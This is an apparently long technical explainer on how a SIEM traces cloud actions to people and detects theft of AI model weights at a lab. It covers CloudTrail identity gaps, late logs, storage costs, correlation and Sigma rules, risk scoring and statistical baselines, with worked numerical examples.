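Tracing an action to a person can require logs from more than one account. In an example from AWS, a user called John takes on a role in another account, and CloudTrail writes a record in each. The record in his own account names him as the caller, while the caller field in the other has only an account number and an internal identifier. If the model weights were in that second account and a SIEM collected logs only from there, those logs might never show his name. Labs may have many such cases, since large files such as model parameters are expensive to duplicate, and Yi recommends keeping them in one bucket that several accounts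 can read.

The access key ID may also be missing or blank, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, and then the trace can't start.

AWS (2021) introduced a shortcut called source identity in April 2021. A company can require staff to supply an identifier, such as their username, when they take on a role. CloudTrail then records this identifier with most of their later actions. It stays the same when they use one role to take on another, and they can't change it during the session.

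AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes the limits of source identity. AWS doesn't control the value, so a company that lets users type whatever they like could end up with a false name in every record. CloudTrail doesn't capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on someone's behalf. If the identity provider starts sending a source identity before administrators have updated every role connected to the provider, attempts to assume the roles not yet updated will fail.

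Actions taken by programs have to be traced differently. For some AWS services that run code, CloudTrail can identify the function or task that received the credentials. For a training job on an ordinary cloud server, it usually records the server's role and ID. The SIEM then needs the job scheduler's records to identify the job running there and who submitted it. If two jobs shared the server and its role, even those records may not show which one read the file.

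### What a failed trace does to a baseline

Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) studied CloudTrail logs from five organisations in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*. Although they work at the security company CrowdStrike, they call finding the account responsible "not simple". Their software uses access keys and session names to look for the original account. When that fails, it uses AWS's internal identifier for the caller instead. They don't report how often this happened.

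For temporary credentials, the user identifier in the logs includes the session name. If that name changes every session, as with "botocore-session-1793036112", one researcher can look like a new user each time. New users have no baseline, so the SIEM has to either alert on all of them or ignore them.

Sumo Logic's release note *August 27, 2024* (2024) describes a SIEM that uses the source identity if there is one and otherwise the session name. This can cause false positives when names change. An earlier method reduced those false positives but hid which users had taken on roles, so the SIEM could miss real attacks.

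Assigning everything to the shared role has a different cost. Suppose 30 researchers use one role, and each reads about 4 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte. The role's normal total is then 120 gigabytes. If the researchers' daily amounts vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √30, or about 5.5 gigabytes. One night a researcher reads 9 gigabytes, which scores 5 against her own baseline, and the others read their usual amounts. Against the role's baseline, the score is:

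(125 − 120) / 5.5 ≈ 0.9

A very unusual night for her is thus an ordinary night for the role.

Marking such records as unresolved and trying again later is safer, since the AssumeRole record may be late. The share of sensitive file reads that stay unresolved is also worth tracking, because no personal baseline covers those reads.

### Clocks, late records and duplicates

The SIEM should store two times for each record: when the event happened and when the record arrived. The event time depends on the source's clock. If the researcher's laptop were fifteen minutes fast, Sysmon would date the copy command to 18:19:58, long after the first file reads. A rule that looked for the command followed by the reads would miss the sequence. Time-zone mistakes can shift records by whole hours. Most organisations therefore synchronise their machines to a common time source and store all times in UTC.

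Searching by arrival time catches records that arrive late. With the average CloudTrail delay that Cox measured, a search that runs every five minutes and covers only events from the past five minutes would miss roughly half of them. The search should instead pick up every record that has arrived since the last run, then use the event times to find what else happened around the same time. This also works for a record that arrives 16 hours late, provided the SIEM can still search the events around it.

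A forwarder that loses its connection may send the same log file twice, which can make an 800-gigabyte copy look like 1,600 gigabytes. Each CloudTrail record has an event ID that lets the SIEM discard duplicates. The two records of John's cross-account request have different event IDs, but both contain the same shared event ID, which links them.

### Storage, retention and the security data lake

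Hot storage keeps recent records indexed on fast disks, where a search takes seconds. Cold storage keeps older records as compressed files that cost much less to store but may take minutes or hours to search.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that organisations new to detection keep administrative and security events for at least a year, and informational logs that give context for 90 days. Beyond that, it says the retention period should reflect how long the organisation takes to detect threats. Suppose a lab classed file reads as informational and deleted those logs after 90 days. If a thief took 20 gigabytes a day for 100 days, the records of the first 200 gigabytes would be gone by the last day. If the lab discovered the theft six months later, it would have no records of the file reads involved.

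A classic SIEM indexes everything on arrival and is usually priced by the gigabyte. A security data lake keeps the records as files in cheap cloud storage, and separate software searches them when needed. The lake makes long retention affordable, but searches are usually slower and the customer needs engineers to organise the files. Many organisations combine the two, as the guidance recommends, by keeping everything in the lake and sending the SIEM what it needs for alerts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* strongly discourages using a SIEM to store all logs.

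### Logging 1.7 billion file reads a day

Take a training cluster of 1,000 hosts (servers), each reading 20 files a second from cloud storage:

1,000 × 20 × 86,400 seconds = 1.728 billion records a day

1.728 billion × 1.5 kilobytes ≈ 2.6 terabytes a day

CloudTrail would charge about $1,700 a day for these records, or $630,000 a year. At an assumed SIEM price of $2 per gigabyte, indexing them would cost another $1.9 million a year. Storing a year's records, about 950 terabytes, would cost around $20,000 a month at Amazon's standard rates, and less with compression.

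The Australian guidance suggests that organisations with over 5,000 staff plan for at least 1 terabyte of logs, and ideally 2.5. It doesn't give a period, but SIEM licences usually count data per day. If these figures are daily, one log source from this cluster would use up the whole volume suggested for the largest organisations.

A lab can cut log volume in several ways. The figures below are based on three assumptions: merging repeats works as well as it did for Nandan and colleagues, one read in a thousand fails, and the weights bucket receives 200,000 reads a day.

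| Approach | Records a day | Data a day | What the SOC gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.7 billion | 2.6 TB | Nothing from this source |
| Keep only the main fields, about 300 bytes | 1.7 billion | 0.5 TB | Fields that nobody expected to need |
| Merge repeats within 30 minutes | 37 million to 810 million | 56 GB to 1.2 TB | Exact times, and often file names |
| Log only the weights bucket | 200,000 | 0.3 GB | Copies in other buckets, and all reads of data and code |
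| Log only failed reads | 1.7 million | 2.6 GB | Every successful read |

Merging looks like the best compromise, although the reduction in events varies widely. Nandan and colleagues merged events from the same half-hour that had the same account, resource, action, program and errors. This reduced the number of events about 46-fold at one organisation but only about twofold at two others. For files in S3, they kept the bucket's name and dropped the file's. The researcher's 100,000 reads, spread over an hour and 47 minutes, would become four or five records. The SOC can still see that 800 gigabytes left the bucket if each record includes the total number of bytes, but otherwise the copy looks like four or five reads.

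Logging only failures would be a poor choice for a lab, because a thief with valid credentials can copy everything without causing an error, and so leave no record. A table from the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists "Errors Only" for GetObject, the action that reads a file in S3. But the table also lists all CloudTrail logs and all server access logs, so it's unclear whether the Centre recommends logging successful reads.

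Leaving logging off saves the most money, but the lab can't recover the unlogged events later. If it instead sends all logs to the data lake and only a selection to the SIEM, it still pays for CloudTrail and storage but avoids most of the indexing cost. Investigators can then go back to the full records, although rules that run only in the SIEM won't have checked the records that weren't sent there.

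### The 2025 government guidance on priorities, cost and staff

The Australian guidance came out on 27 May 2025 in three parts: one for executives, one for practitioners and one on which logs to collect first. IC News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance* lists co-signers from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, the Czech Republic and Singapore. In July 2026 the practitioner part still listed 27 May 2025 as its last update.

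The guidance on priority logs loosely ranks 14 kinds of log source. Endpoint detection software comes first, followed by network devices and three groups of logs from Microsoft Windows systems. Cloud platforms are eighth, containers ninth, Linux machines thirteenth and Apple computers last. The ranking is meant for a typical office network, and the guidance tells organisations to adapt it to their own threats. A lab that trains models on Linux servers in the cloud would have good reason to move cloud, container and Linux logs near the top.

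It also advises adding sources gradually. The practitioner part says a team should first check whether its existing sources are useful for detection. A source can also be incomplete. If only 10 of 12 login servers send their logs, the SIEM can't detect anything that happens on the other two.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns executives that most SIEM prices depend on the amount of data and that staff tend to add more data over time. Without a cap, the bill can become very large. Some products' default settings increase the volume further, and some products work fully only with others from the same vendor.

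Organisations that run a SIEM themselves should expect to need several full-time staff to configure and maintain it. The necessary skills are scarce, training is ongoing, and the work can be very stressful for long periods. If they outsource the work, the outside firm may miss subtle activity that someone who knows the network would recognise. The centre adds that security staff need the authority to ask people what they did on the network. For example, they may need to ask a researcher why a log shows 800 gigabytes going to her laptop.

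## How correlation rules combine events into an alert

After the SIEM converts its records to one format and links them to people, it can check them against correlation rules. In most products, a rule is a saved search that runs every few minutes and raises an alert when it finds a match. The evidence on how well rules work comes from public rule collections, software vendors and academic experiments, not from AI labs.

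### Five types of rule

The simplest rule matches a single record. CloudTrail has an action called StopLogging, which turns its logging off, and few people ever have a good reason to use it:

```
WHEN   action = StopLogging
ALERT  "Someone turned off CloudTrail"
```

A threshold rule counts or adds up records over a time window:

```
SUM    bytes read from the weights bucket
BY     person
OVER   1 hour
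ALERT  if the sum is more than 100 GB
```

This rule could catch the researcher's 800-gigabyte copy about 13 minutes after it began, when the total would pass 100 gigabytes. A rule can also set a threshold for the number of different values, such as the different repositories one account copies in an hour.

A SIEM that adds up each clock hour separately can miss activity that spans two windows. For example, 160 gigabytes read between 17:40 and 18:20 could count as 80 in each hour, and neither total would raise an alert. TeskaLabs' *How to write a window correlation rule* therefore recommends overlapping windows.

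A sequence rule requires events in a certain order, joined by a shared value:

```
SEQUENCE BY access key, WITHIN 1 hour
  1. someone creates the key
  2. someone uses the key from outside the company network
ALERT
```

If the rule didn't require both events to involve the same key, it would match whenever one person created a key and somebody else used a different one. Sequence rules also take more work to run, because the SIEM has to track every new key for an hour. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* advises against sequence rules where a single match or a count would do.

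A first-seen rule compares a record with a list of earlier values, which is the crudest way to measure rarity:

```
WHEN   a sign-in succeeds
AND    this person has not used this device in the past 90 days
ALERT
```

The last type alerts when an expected event doesn't happen:

```
WHEN   a training server starts
AND    no endpoint record arrives from it within 10 minutes
ALERT
```

Absence rules can reveal a sensor that someone has switched off, but a slow log delivery looks exactly the same.

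### Sigma, a shared format for rules

Each SIEM has its own search language, so a rule written for one product doesn't run on another. Sigma is an open format that gets around this. The StopLogging rule looks roughly like this in Sigma:

```
title: CloudTrail logging stopped
logsource:
  product: aws
  service: cloudtrail
detection:
  selection:
    eventName: StopLogging
  condition: selection
level: high
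```

A converter translates the file into the language of a particular SIEM. SigmaHQ, the project behind the format, publishes more than 3,000 free rules, and detection engineers review each other's contributions.

Combining several events is harder to standardise. SigmaHQ's *Backends* lists conversions for counts, sums, averages, medians, percentiles, and events that occur close together, with or without a fixed order. It lists none for first-seen values or missing events, so a team has to write rules for those in its SIEM's own language. Support for the format also varies by product. AlphaSOC, a vendor whose product runs Sigma rules, does not support ordered sequences, so the access-key rule above could not check the order of events there.

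### Version control and tests

*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) cites a 2015 survey of SIEM products that named rule quality and upkeep as the main obstacles to accurate detection. Many teams now treat rules like software. They keep the rules in a version-control system such as Git, which records every change and its author, and a colleague reviews each change before it goes live.

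The rules also need tests. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) lists three that earlier work recommends. A unit test runs the rule on a few known examples. For the 100-gigabyte rule, the 800-gigabyte copy should raise an alert and an ordinary day's 4 gigabytes should not. A backtest runs the rule on past logs to count the alerts it would have raised. In a staged deployment, the rule runs on live data for a while before its alerts go to the whole SOC.

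Unit tests can catch errors introduced when a rule is edited. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) describes a public rule from Splunk, a SIEM vendor, that alerts when one AWS user creates an access key for another. In July 2021, its maintainers alternated between two names for the field that holds the acting user. In 2022, an edit briefly inverted the condition, so the rule matched people who created keys for themselves. In 2024, a stray word got into the search and stayed there until the next revision. A single test record that should match could have exposed the inverted condition before release.

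A rule that passes its tests may still fail on new attacks, though. Teuwen and colleagues had 60 people, mostly master's students in cybersecurity, write rules for Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic. Participants could check their rules against a few recorded examples, and the researchers also ran the rules on a larger hidden set. Across all the tests, the average participant's rules had a precision of 0.84 and a recall (the share of attacks detected) of 0.59. The precision figure is somewhat inflated because a rule that never raised an alert scored a perfect 1.

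Only about half of the participants kept improving a rule after it passed the visible tests, and most of their changes barely improved its results on the hidden tests. Three professionals from a SOC reached a recall of 0.65. Three people are too few to show that experience makes no difference, but their result suggests that experience can't make up for a shortage of examples. Suricata rules match network traffic rather than SIEM records, but someone writing a SIEM rule from one or two past incidents faces the same shortage.

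### A rule that joins three sources

Suppose an intruder has a researcher's password. They sign in from their own laptop, connect to her development server in the lab's cloud, take on a role she has never used and send a checkpoint from the server to an outside address. The identity provider, CloudTrail and the flow log each record part of this. One rule can join them:

```
A  identity provider: a sign-in succeeds
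     device is new for this person in the past 90 days
B  CloudTrail: an AssumeRole request succeeds
     role is new for this person in the past 90 days
C  flow log: traffic to addresses outside the lab
     sum of bytes is more than 50 GB

JOIN    A.person = B.person
        B.source_address = C.source_address
ORDER   A, then B, then C
WINDOW  60 minutes from A to the end of C
ALERT   with the person, device, role, server and destination
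```

No field appears in all three records. The rule matches the sign-in to the role by person, and the role to the traffic by the server's address, so CloudTrail's record has to contain both the person and the address. Some search languages support this kind of matching directly. Humio's *correlate()*, for example, can link one event to a second through one field and to a third through another.

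Joining the events removes most of the false positives. Take a lab with 2,000 staff, 40 sign-ins from new devices a day and 60 first-time role assumptions, where 5% of servers send more than 50 gigabytes out in any given hour. As single alerts, the first two signals alone would produce 100 alerts a day. If the three signals were independent and everyone worked an eight-hour day, the number of accidental matches would be:

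40 × (60 / 2,000) / 8 × 0.05 = 0.0075 a day

That is about one every 130 days. The true rate would be higher because the signals aren't independent. A new employee, for example, has a new laptop, uses every role for the first time and may well copy a large dataset in the first week.

The rule can also miss the theft it describes, even when all three sources are switched on.

Late logs are the most common problem. Elastic's sample sequence rule runs every five minutes and searches the past six. That is long enough to find two events seconds apart on one laptop, but a rule for a sequence that takes an hour has to search at least the past hour plus the delivery delay. A ten-minute flow record may also start before the role assumption and end after it, so a rule that requires the flow to start later would exclude that record.

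Shared addresses can break the second join. Servers in a private network often reach AWS through a gateway with one public address. CloudTrail then records the gateway's address while the flow log records the server's own, so the two never match. Joining on the gateway's address would be worse, because the rule would then attribute every server's traffic to the researcher. Sending the role requests through a VPC endpoint avoids the mismatch, because CloudTrail then records the server's private address. If the lab exempts Amazon's storage addresses because training jobs use them all day, the rule will also miss an upload to the thief's own bucket.

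A broken identity trace affects the first join. If the SIEM can't link the role assumption to the researcher, the rule has no person to match and doesn't fire. If it treats each session as a new person, every role looks new and the new-role condition filters nothing out. Even if each of the three records is present, on time and correctly attributed 90% of the time, all three are usable in only 73% of cases (0.9³), assuming the failures are independent.

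An intruder who waits two hours before sending the data also escapes the rule. In a post about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Elastic warns that rules that look for a sequence of events are easier to evade than rules that look for a single sign of an outcome, such as someone collecting stored credentials.

### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting does not require events to occur in a fixed order. In Splunk's version, a weak signal adds points to the score of a person or machine without alerting anyone. A second rule adds up the points and alerts an analyst when the total passes a limit. The analyst then sees all the signals together.

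Splunk gives a period of seven days as an example, within which old points count as much as new ones. Google Cloud's *Adoption Guide* describes a system in which signals lose weight as they age. A simple way to do this is to halve each signal's points after a fixed time, the half-life:

total = sum of points × 0.5^(age / half-life)

The table applies both methods to one account. The points are invented, the half-life is two days, and the limit is 100, the same limit as in an example from Splunk's guide. All the signals arrive at 09:00.

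| Day | Signal | Points | Seven-day sum | Total with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Sign-in from a new device | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tuesday | First use of a role | 30 | 60 | 51 |
| Thursday | First copy of another team's repository | 20 | 80 | 46 |
| Friday | 60 GB sent to an outside address | 50 | 130 | 82 |

Tuesday's total is the 30 new points plus Monday's 30, which have decayed to 21. On Friday the seven-day sum raises an alert but the decaying total doesn't. If the four signals had come within six hours, both methods would have raised an alert.

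A longer half-life would catch the slower thief, but it would also raise the totals of people whose work regularly looks odd. An engineer who sets up new servers might collect 20 points every day. With the two-day half-life, the engineer's total levels off at about 68, below the limit, while the seven-day sum passes 100 on the sixth day and stays above it.

Risk-based alerting doesn't require events to follow a fixed sequence, but it depends just as heavily on identity resolution. In an example from Splunk, a username has 40 points and an email address has 60. The SIEM links them to the same person, so both show a total of 100. Without that link, it would treat them as two accounts well below the limit. If the SIEM wrongly treats a range of addresses as one machine, it adds together points from unrelated computers. Points can also outlast the problem that caused them, because an infected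 server keeps its score after engineers wipe it and reinstall it under the same name.

The points given to each signal are a matter of judgement, and signals with a common cause inflate the total. For example, a replacement laptop may trigger separate warnings for a new device, a new browser and a new network address. Splunk describes a rule that also requires signals from different data sources and attack techniques, which should reduce this double counting.

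### How often attackers can evade public rules

Many rules match text in a command, so an attacker can often avoid detection by rewording the command without changing what it does. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) measured how common this is among 292 Sigma rules for programs starting on Windows. For each rule, they carried out the action it was meant to detect, confirmed that the rule matched, and then looked for a wording that had the same effect without matching any rule in the collection.

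Uetz and colleagues could fully evade 110 of the rules (38%) and partly evade another 19 (7%). For 51 more, they suspected an evasion was possible but couldn't confirm it. A further 12 were broken and did not detect what they were meant to. Attackers can practise evading the rules in the same way, because the rules are public. Uetz and colleagues add that people also evade rules by accident, when they type a command differently from the rule's author.

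The rules date from February 2021, and maintainers have since revised many of them, but no author can anticipate every wording. The result probably applies less to cloud audit logs. AWS writes the action name in a CloudTrail record, so an intruder can't reword StopLogging, though they may find another action with a similar effect.

Uetz and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to detect reworded commands. It learned from the text of the rules and from harmless events on a network. Using four weeks of data from an organisation with more than 50,000 users, it caught 70% of their 512 evasions without a false alert. However, the data came from machines that mainly ran a remote browser and related programs, with only 266 different program names in 155 million events. Researchers who write and run new code every day would be much harder to tell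 apart from attackers.

### What ATT&CK coverage measures

Security teams often judge a set of rules by its coverage of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Coverage usually means the share of techniques that have at least one rule. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) counts around 670 techniques and sub-techniques and describes matching rules to them by hand as slow and error-prone. Such errors could lead two teams with identical rules to report different coverage.

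A weak rule also adds as much to the coverage score as a strong one. A lab with one rule for each of 335 techniques would report 50% coverage. If its rules were as easy to evade as those Uetz and colleagues tested, an attacker could fully evade 38% of them, leaving working rules for about 31% of the catalogue. A score of 100% isn't a sensible goal, because some techniques, such as reading about a company's staff on public websites, leave nothing in the company's logs.

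Tests against simulated attacks provide better evidence. MITRE has run them on endpoint products every year since 2018. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) notes that MITRE publishes the results without interpreting them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic listed existing rules for each stage of the attack. It doesn't claim complete coverage, and a list made after the attack can't show how many false positives those rules would raise on an ordinary day.

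### What rules do better than learned baselines

A rule for a known technique works from its first day. The StopLogging rule, for example, applies even to an account too new to have a baseline. A rule with a fixed limit can also catch harmful behaviour that has become normal. If an insider has read too much every day for a year, another day of the same reading matches their baseline but still exceeds the limit.

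Alerts from rules are also easier to act on than anomaly scores, because an analyst who reads "Someone turned off CloudTrail" knows what to check. Uetz and colleagues give this and the many false alerts from anomaly detection as main reasons why organisations rely on rules.

A correlation rule gives the same result for the same records until somebody edits it, except in first-seen rules, whose lists of known values keep changing. A baseline changes with the account's behaviour, so a thief who slowly increases their daily downloads can make the larger downloads look normal.

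Predictable rules still need regular work. Long and Evans studied the histories of 6,859 public rules from Sigma and Splunk and found that about 56% had their detection logic changed at least once. Nearly a third of the rules that were at least three years old were changed more than two years after they were written. Between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between catching more attacks and raising fewer false positives, according to labels that a language model assigned and people checked. But a colleague could review and undo each of those changes, which is rarely possible when a baseline drifts.

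## How statistics define normal behaviour for an account

A rule that alerts at 100 gigabytes an hour applies the same limit to everyone. It would flag an engineer who often reads 150 gigabytes in an hour, but miss a recruiter who copies 90 gigabytes from the weights bucket after never having read a file there. A baseline replaces the shared limit with one calculated from each account's own records or those of similar accounts.

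The formulas here are standard in statistics, and the worked examples use invented numbers. The evidence on real products comes from their vendors, not from AI labs.

### Choosing what to measure

The first choice is the entity, meaning whose behaviour the baseline describes.

| Entity | What its baseline can reveal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A stolen login, or an insider collecting files | The SIEM fails to trace some sessions to the person |
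| Service account | Someone using a program's credentials | Many different jobs share the account |
| Host | A server that starts sending data out | Many people use the server |
| API key | A stolen key, or a customer whose use changes | The customer spreads requests over many keys |

Many products track several of these at once. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, builds profiles of users, hosts, network addresses and applications, according to the company's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*. Service accounts are often the easiest to model. A nightly job that reads the same files at the same time has a steady baseline, so even a small departure stands out.

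The team then picks features, the properties to measure. A feature can be an amount (gigabytes read), a count (repositories copied in an hour) or a category (the country of a sign-in), and each type needs a different formula.

The team also has to decide how much time each measurement covers, such as an hour or a day, and how far back the history goes. A short history adapts quickly to a new job but contains few measurements. A long one is steadier but may describe work the person finished months ago.

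The SIEM compares today's behaviour with the account's own past, a group of peers or the whole organisation.

### A robust score for amounts

The simplest anomaly score is the number of standard deviations between a day's activity and the account's mean. One extreme day in the history raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which can hide the next extreme day.

The robust z-score uses the median, or middle value, instead of the mean. In place of the standard deviation it uses the MAD (median absolute deviation), the median distance of the daily values from their own median:

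score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

In a bell curve, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle. Multiplying by 0.6745 therefore puts the score on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score.

Suppose a developer read 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 16 gigabytes on his last seven working days. (A real baseline would use more days.) The median is 12. The distances from 12 are 4, 3, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 4, and their median is 3. Today he reads 60 gigabytes:

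0.6745 × (60 − 12) / 3 ≈ 10.8

If he had copied a large dataset on the last day, making that day's total 400 gigabytes instead of 16, the median and the MAD would stay at 12 and 3, and today's score would still be 10.8. But the mean would rise to 67 and the standard deviation to about 147, so the ordinary score would rate today's 60 gigabytes as slightly below average.

A score of 10.8 doesn't show how often such a day would occur by chance. Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, notes that a common rule, which flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, assumes that normal data follow a bell curve. If they did, a day more than three standard deviations above the mean would occur about once in 740 days. Such days are more common in download records, which usually contain many days with small volumes and a few with enormous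 ones. Taking the logarithm of each day's volume before scoring often helps, because the score then reflects how many times larger than usual the volume was.

The formula suits amounts that vary from day to day. It fails for an account that reads nothing on most days, because the MAD is zero and the formula divides by it. The usual fixes are to set a minimum MAD or to treat any activity as a rare event.

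### The same 60 gigabytes against the team

Suppose the developer's team began a new training run that morning, and seven colleagues read 41, 48, 52, 55, 58, 63 and 70 gigabytes. Their median is 55 and their MAD is 7. The developer's score against them is:

0.6745 × (60 − 55) / 7 ≈ 0.5

Sixty gigabytes was far more than usual for him, but normal for his team that day. A SIEM that compared it only with his past activity would probably raise an alert, while one that also required a high peer score would not.

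A low peer score doesn't prove he did nothing wrong, though. He could use the busy day to copy 60 gigabytes of something else, and the total would look the same. An analyst would need to check whether he read the same files as his colleagues.

Each combination of scores has several possible explanations:

| Against his own past | Against peers that day | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
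|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A task that only he was given | A stolen login |
| High | Low | A new project for the whole team | Theft on a busy day |
| Low | High | A job unlike his colleagues' jobs | A theft that has gone on for months |
| Low | Low | Normal work | Theft in small amounts |

A high peer score is a weak signal for someone who always reads more than the rest of the team. One remedy is to score each person against their own past, then compare those scores within the team to see whose reading rose more than their colleagues'.

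The peer group can come from the organisation chart, but at a lab the chart may not show who works on which training run. Splunk also forms peer groups by clustering accounts that behave alike. These groups can match the real work more closely, but an insider who gradually downloads more may end up in a group of heavy downloaders, where the downloads look normal.

### Time of day and old habits

A developer's account might make about 200 file requests an hour during the working day and two an hour at night. If an intruder used it to make 60 requests in the hour after 03:00, that number would be well within the account's range for the whole day but far above its range for the night.

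The most detailed approach is a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week, so that the SIEM compares Monday at 10:00 only with earlier Mondays at 10:00. But a 60-day history contains only eight or nine examples of each hour, which is very few for a reliable median. Merging similar hours into groups such as working hours, evenings and weekends gives each baseline more data. Service accounts need their own groups because a training job may save a checkpoint every four hours, day and night.

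Habits also change over months. Exponential forgetting gives recent days more weight than old ones, using the same half-life idea as risk scores that decay:

new baseline = λ × old baseline + (1 − λ) × today's value

λ = 0.5^(1 / half-life in days)

With a half-life of 14 days, λ is about 0.952, so today's value has a weight of just under 5% in the new baseline. If the developer moves permanently from 12 to 60 gigabytes a day, his baseline rises to 36 after two weeks and 48 after four.

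A weighted median, by contrast, stays near 12 until the new days carry half the total weight, after about two weeks, and then jumps to around 60. It therefore adjusts to a change more slowly at first but finishes adjusting sooner.

### Small counts

For events that happen only a few times an hour, the usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly k events when the average is μ:

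P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Suppose an account copies two repositories an hour on average, and in one hour it copies nine. The chance of nine or more is about 1 in 4,200. But 2,000 people working eight hours a day produce 16,000 person-hours, so if they all had the same average, each day about four of them would reach nine or more by chance.

The Poisson model also assumes that events occur independently at a steady rate. People often work in bursts, and a script can copy ten repositories in a minute. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with a second number, r, which sets the variance (the square of the standard deviation):

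variance = μ + μ² / r

A smaller r means burstier behaviour. With an average of two and r = 1, the chance of nine or more copies rises to 1 in 38, so the same count is no longer very strange, even though the average hasn't changed. A team should therefore check how bursty an account's history is before trusting a Poisson score.

Once counts reach the hundreds or thousands, the robust z-score on logarithms is usually simpler and works well enough.

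### Actions that an account rarely takes

Actions, countries and devices have no median. For these, a SIEM can estimate how often an account does something and turn the estimate into a rarity score:

score = −log₁₀(p)

Here p is the estimated probability of the action. A score of 1 means that one in ten of the account's actions is of this kind, and a score of 3 means one in a thousand.

An action that the account has never taken would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. Smoothing prevents this by adding a small number, α, to every count:

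p = (times the account took this action + α) / (all its actions + α × number of possible actions)

Take an account with 10,000 recorded actions, 500 possible kinds of action and α = 1:

| Action | Times taken | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 9,000 | 0.857 | 0.07 |
| Listing buckets | 40 | 0.0039 | 2.4 |
| Turning off CloudTrail | 0 | 0.000095 | 4.0 |

The score for an unseen action depends heavily on α, which is chosen rather than measured. With α = 0.01, turning off CloudTrail would score 6.0. The score also depends on the length of the history. With α = 1 and only 20 recorded actions, the same unseen action scores 2.7, which is sensible because its absence from such a short history is weak evidence that it is unusual.

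The rarity of an action does not measure how harmful it is. An employee who opens a billing page for the first time may score as high as one who turns off logging, so products usually combine rarity with a list of actions useful to attackers.

### New staff and new projects

A new account has no past activity to compare with, a problem known as a cold start. One response is to wait. AWS's *GuardDuty RDS Protection*, which covers database login monitoring, warns that a new database may produce no anomalous-login findings for up to two weeks while the service learns what is normal. This detection would miss an intruder during that period, though fixed rules could still catch them.

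Borrowing from peers leaves a smaller gap. The SIEM starts with the team's typical value and gives the person's own history more weight as it grows:

baseline = (n × own value + m × team's value) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of days of history, and m sets how much weight the team's value gets. Suppose a new developer reads 30 gigabytes a day, the team's usual amount is 12, and m is 20. The developer's baseline is 15.6 gigabytes after five days and 25.5 after 60.

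The same method works for rare actions. On the newcomer's first day, an action that makes up 2% of the team's activity scores −log₁₀(0.02), or about 1.7. The method works less well for API customers, whose only peers may be unrelated customers who signed up the same week.

A new project is harder, because the whole team's behaviour departs from its history at once. Comparing team members with one another works from the first day, as it did for the training run. If one person starts a project alone, somebody has to tell the SOC about it, for example through a register that lists the project's staff, storage areas and start date.

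### Honest change and the patient thief

Suppose the amount of data a developer normally reads grows from 12 to 20 gigabytes a day over six months. Against the original baseline, which has a MAD of 3, an ordinary day now scores 1.8 and a busy 27-gigabyte day scores 3.4, so false positives slowly increase. Exponential forgetting solves this by giving older days less weight, which lets the baseline adjust to the developer's recent activity.

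A thief can use the same mechanism. Suppose an insider starts by reading 12 gigabytes a day and reads 2% more each day. After about 81 days, they read 60 gigabytes a day. With a 14-day half-life, no day's reading is more than about 41% above the baseline. If the MAD grows in proportion, the score never passes 1.1.

The remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline, such as one from three months earlier. Against that baseline, the 60-gigabyte day scores 10.8 again. An honest developer whose work had come to need that much data would get the same score, but an analyst can ask the developer about it once, record the reason and reset the second baseline.

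### An intruder in the training period

If an intruder is already stealing data while the SIEM learns an account's normal behaviour, the SIEM counts the theft as part of that behaviour. The effect depends on how long the theft lasts. Suppose the SIEM learns from 60 days of activity, and an intruder takes 20 gigabytes a day through the account of a developer who normally reads 12. The account's daily average over the 60 days is 14 gigabytes if the theft lasts six days, and 32 if it lasts all 60.

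If the intruder was active on 12 of those days, the mean rises from 12 to 16 gigabytes, but the median rises only to about 13. If the intruder was active on 40 of them, the median rises to about 29, and another day with 32 gigabytes of combined work and theft scores about 0.3. Robust statistics can't help when theft occurred on most of the days in the history.

An intruder could realistically be active throughout a short training period. Storm-0558 read its victims' email for about a month before anyone noticed, while many of Sentinel's machine-learning rules train on 7 to 21 days. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs* state that GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, ignores everything that happened before a customer turned it on. If a lab turned it on after a break-in, GuardDuty could therefore learn the intruder's habits as normal.

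The lab can build a baseline from logs that predate the suspected break-in. It can also compare the account with peer accounts that the intruder didn't compromise, or build a new baseline after resetting credentials and rebuilding machines.

It is safer to exclude from the history only the days that analysts found malicious or are still investigating. If every high-scoring day were excluded, the baseline would never adjust to legitimate changes in behaviour, and the developer who moved permanently to 60 gigabytes a day would score 10.8 forever.

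### What Microsoft and AWS say about their baselines

The following details come from the vendors and explain how their products build baselines, but not what share of attacks the products catch. In 2021, for example, AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity* reported that a new model had reduced alerts on anomalous account activity by more than 50% on average. The post gives no count of missed attacks, so the reduction doesn't show that detection improved.

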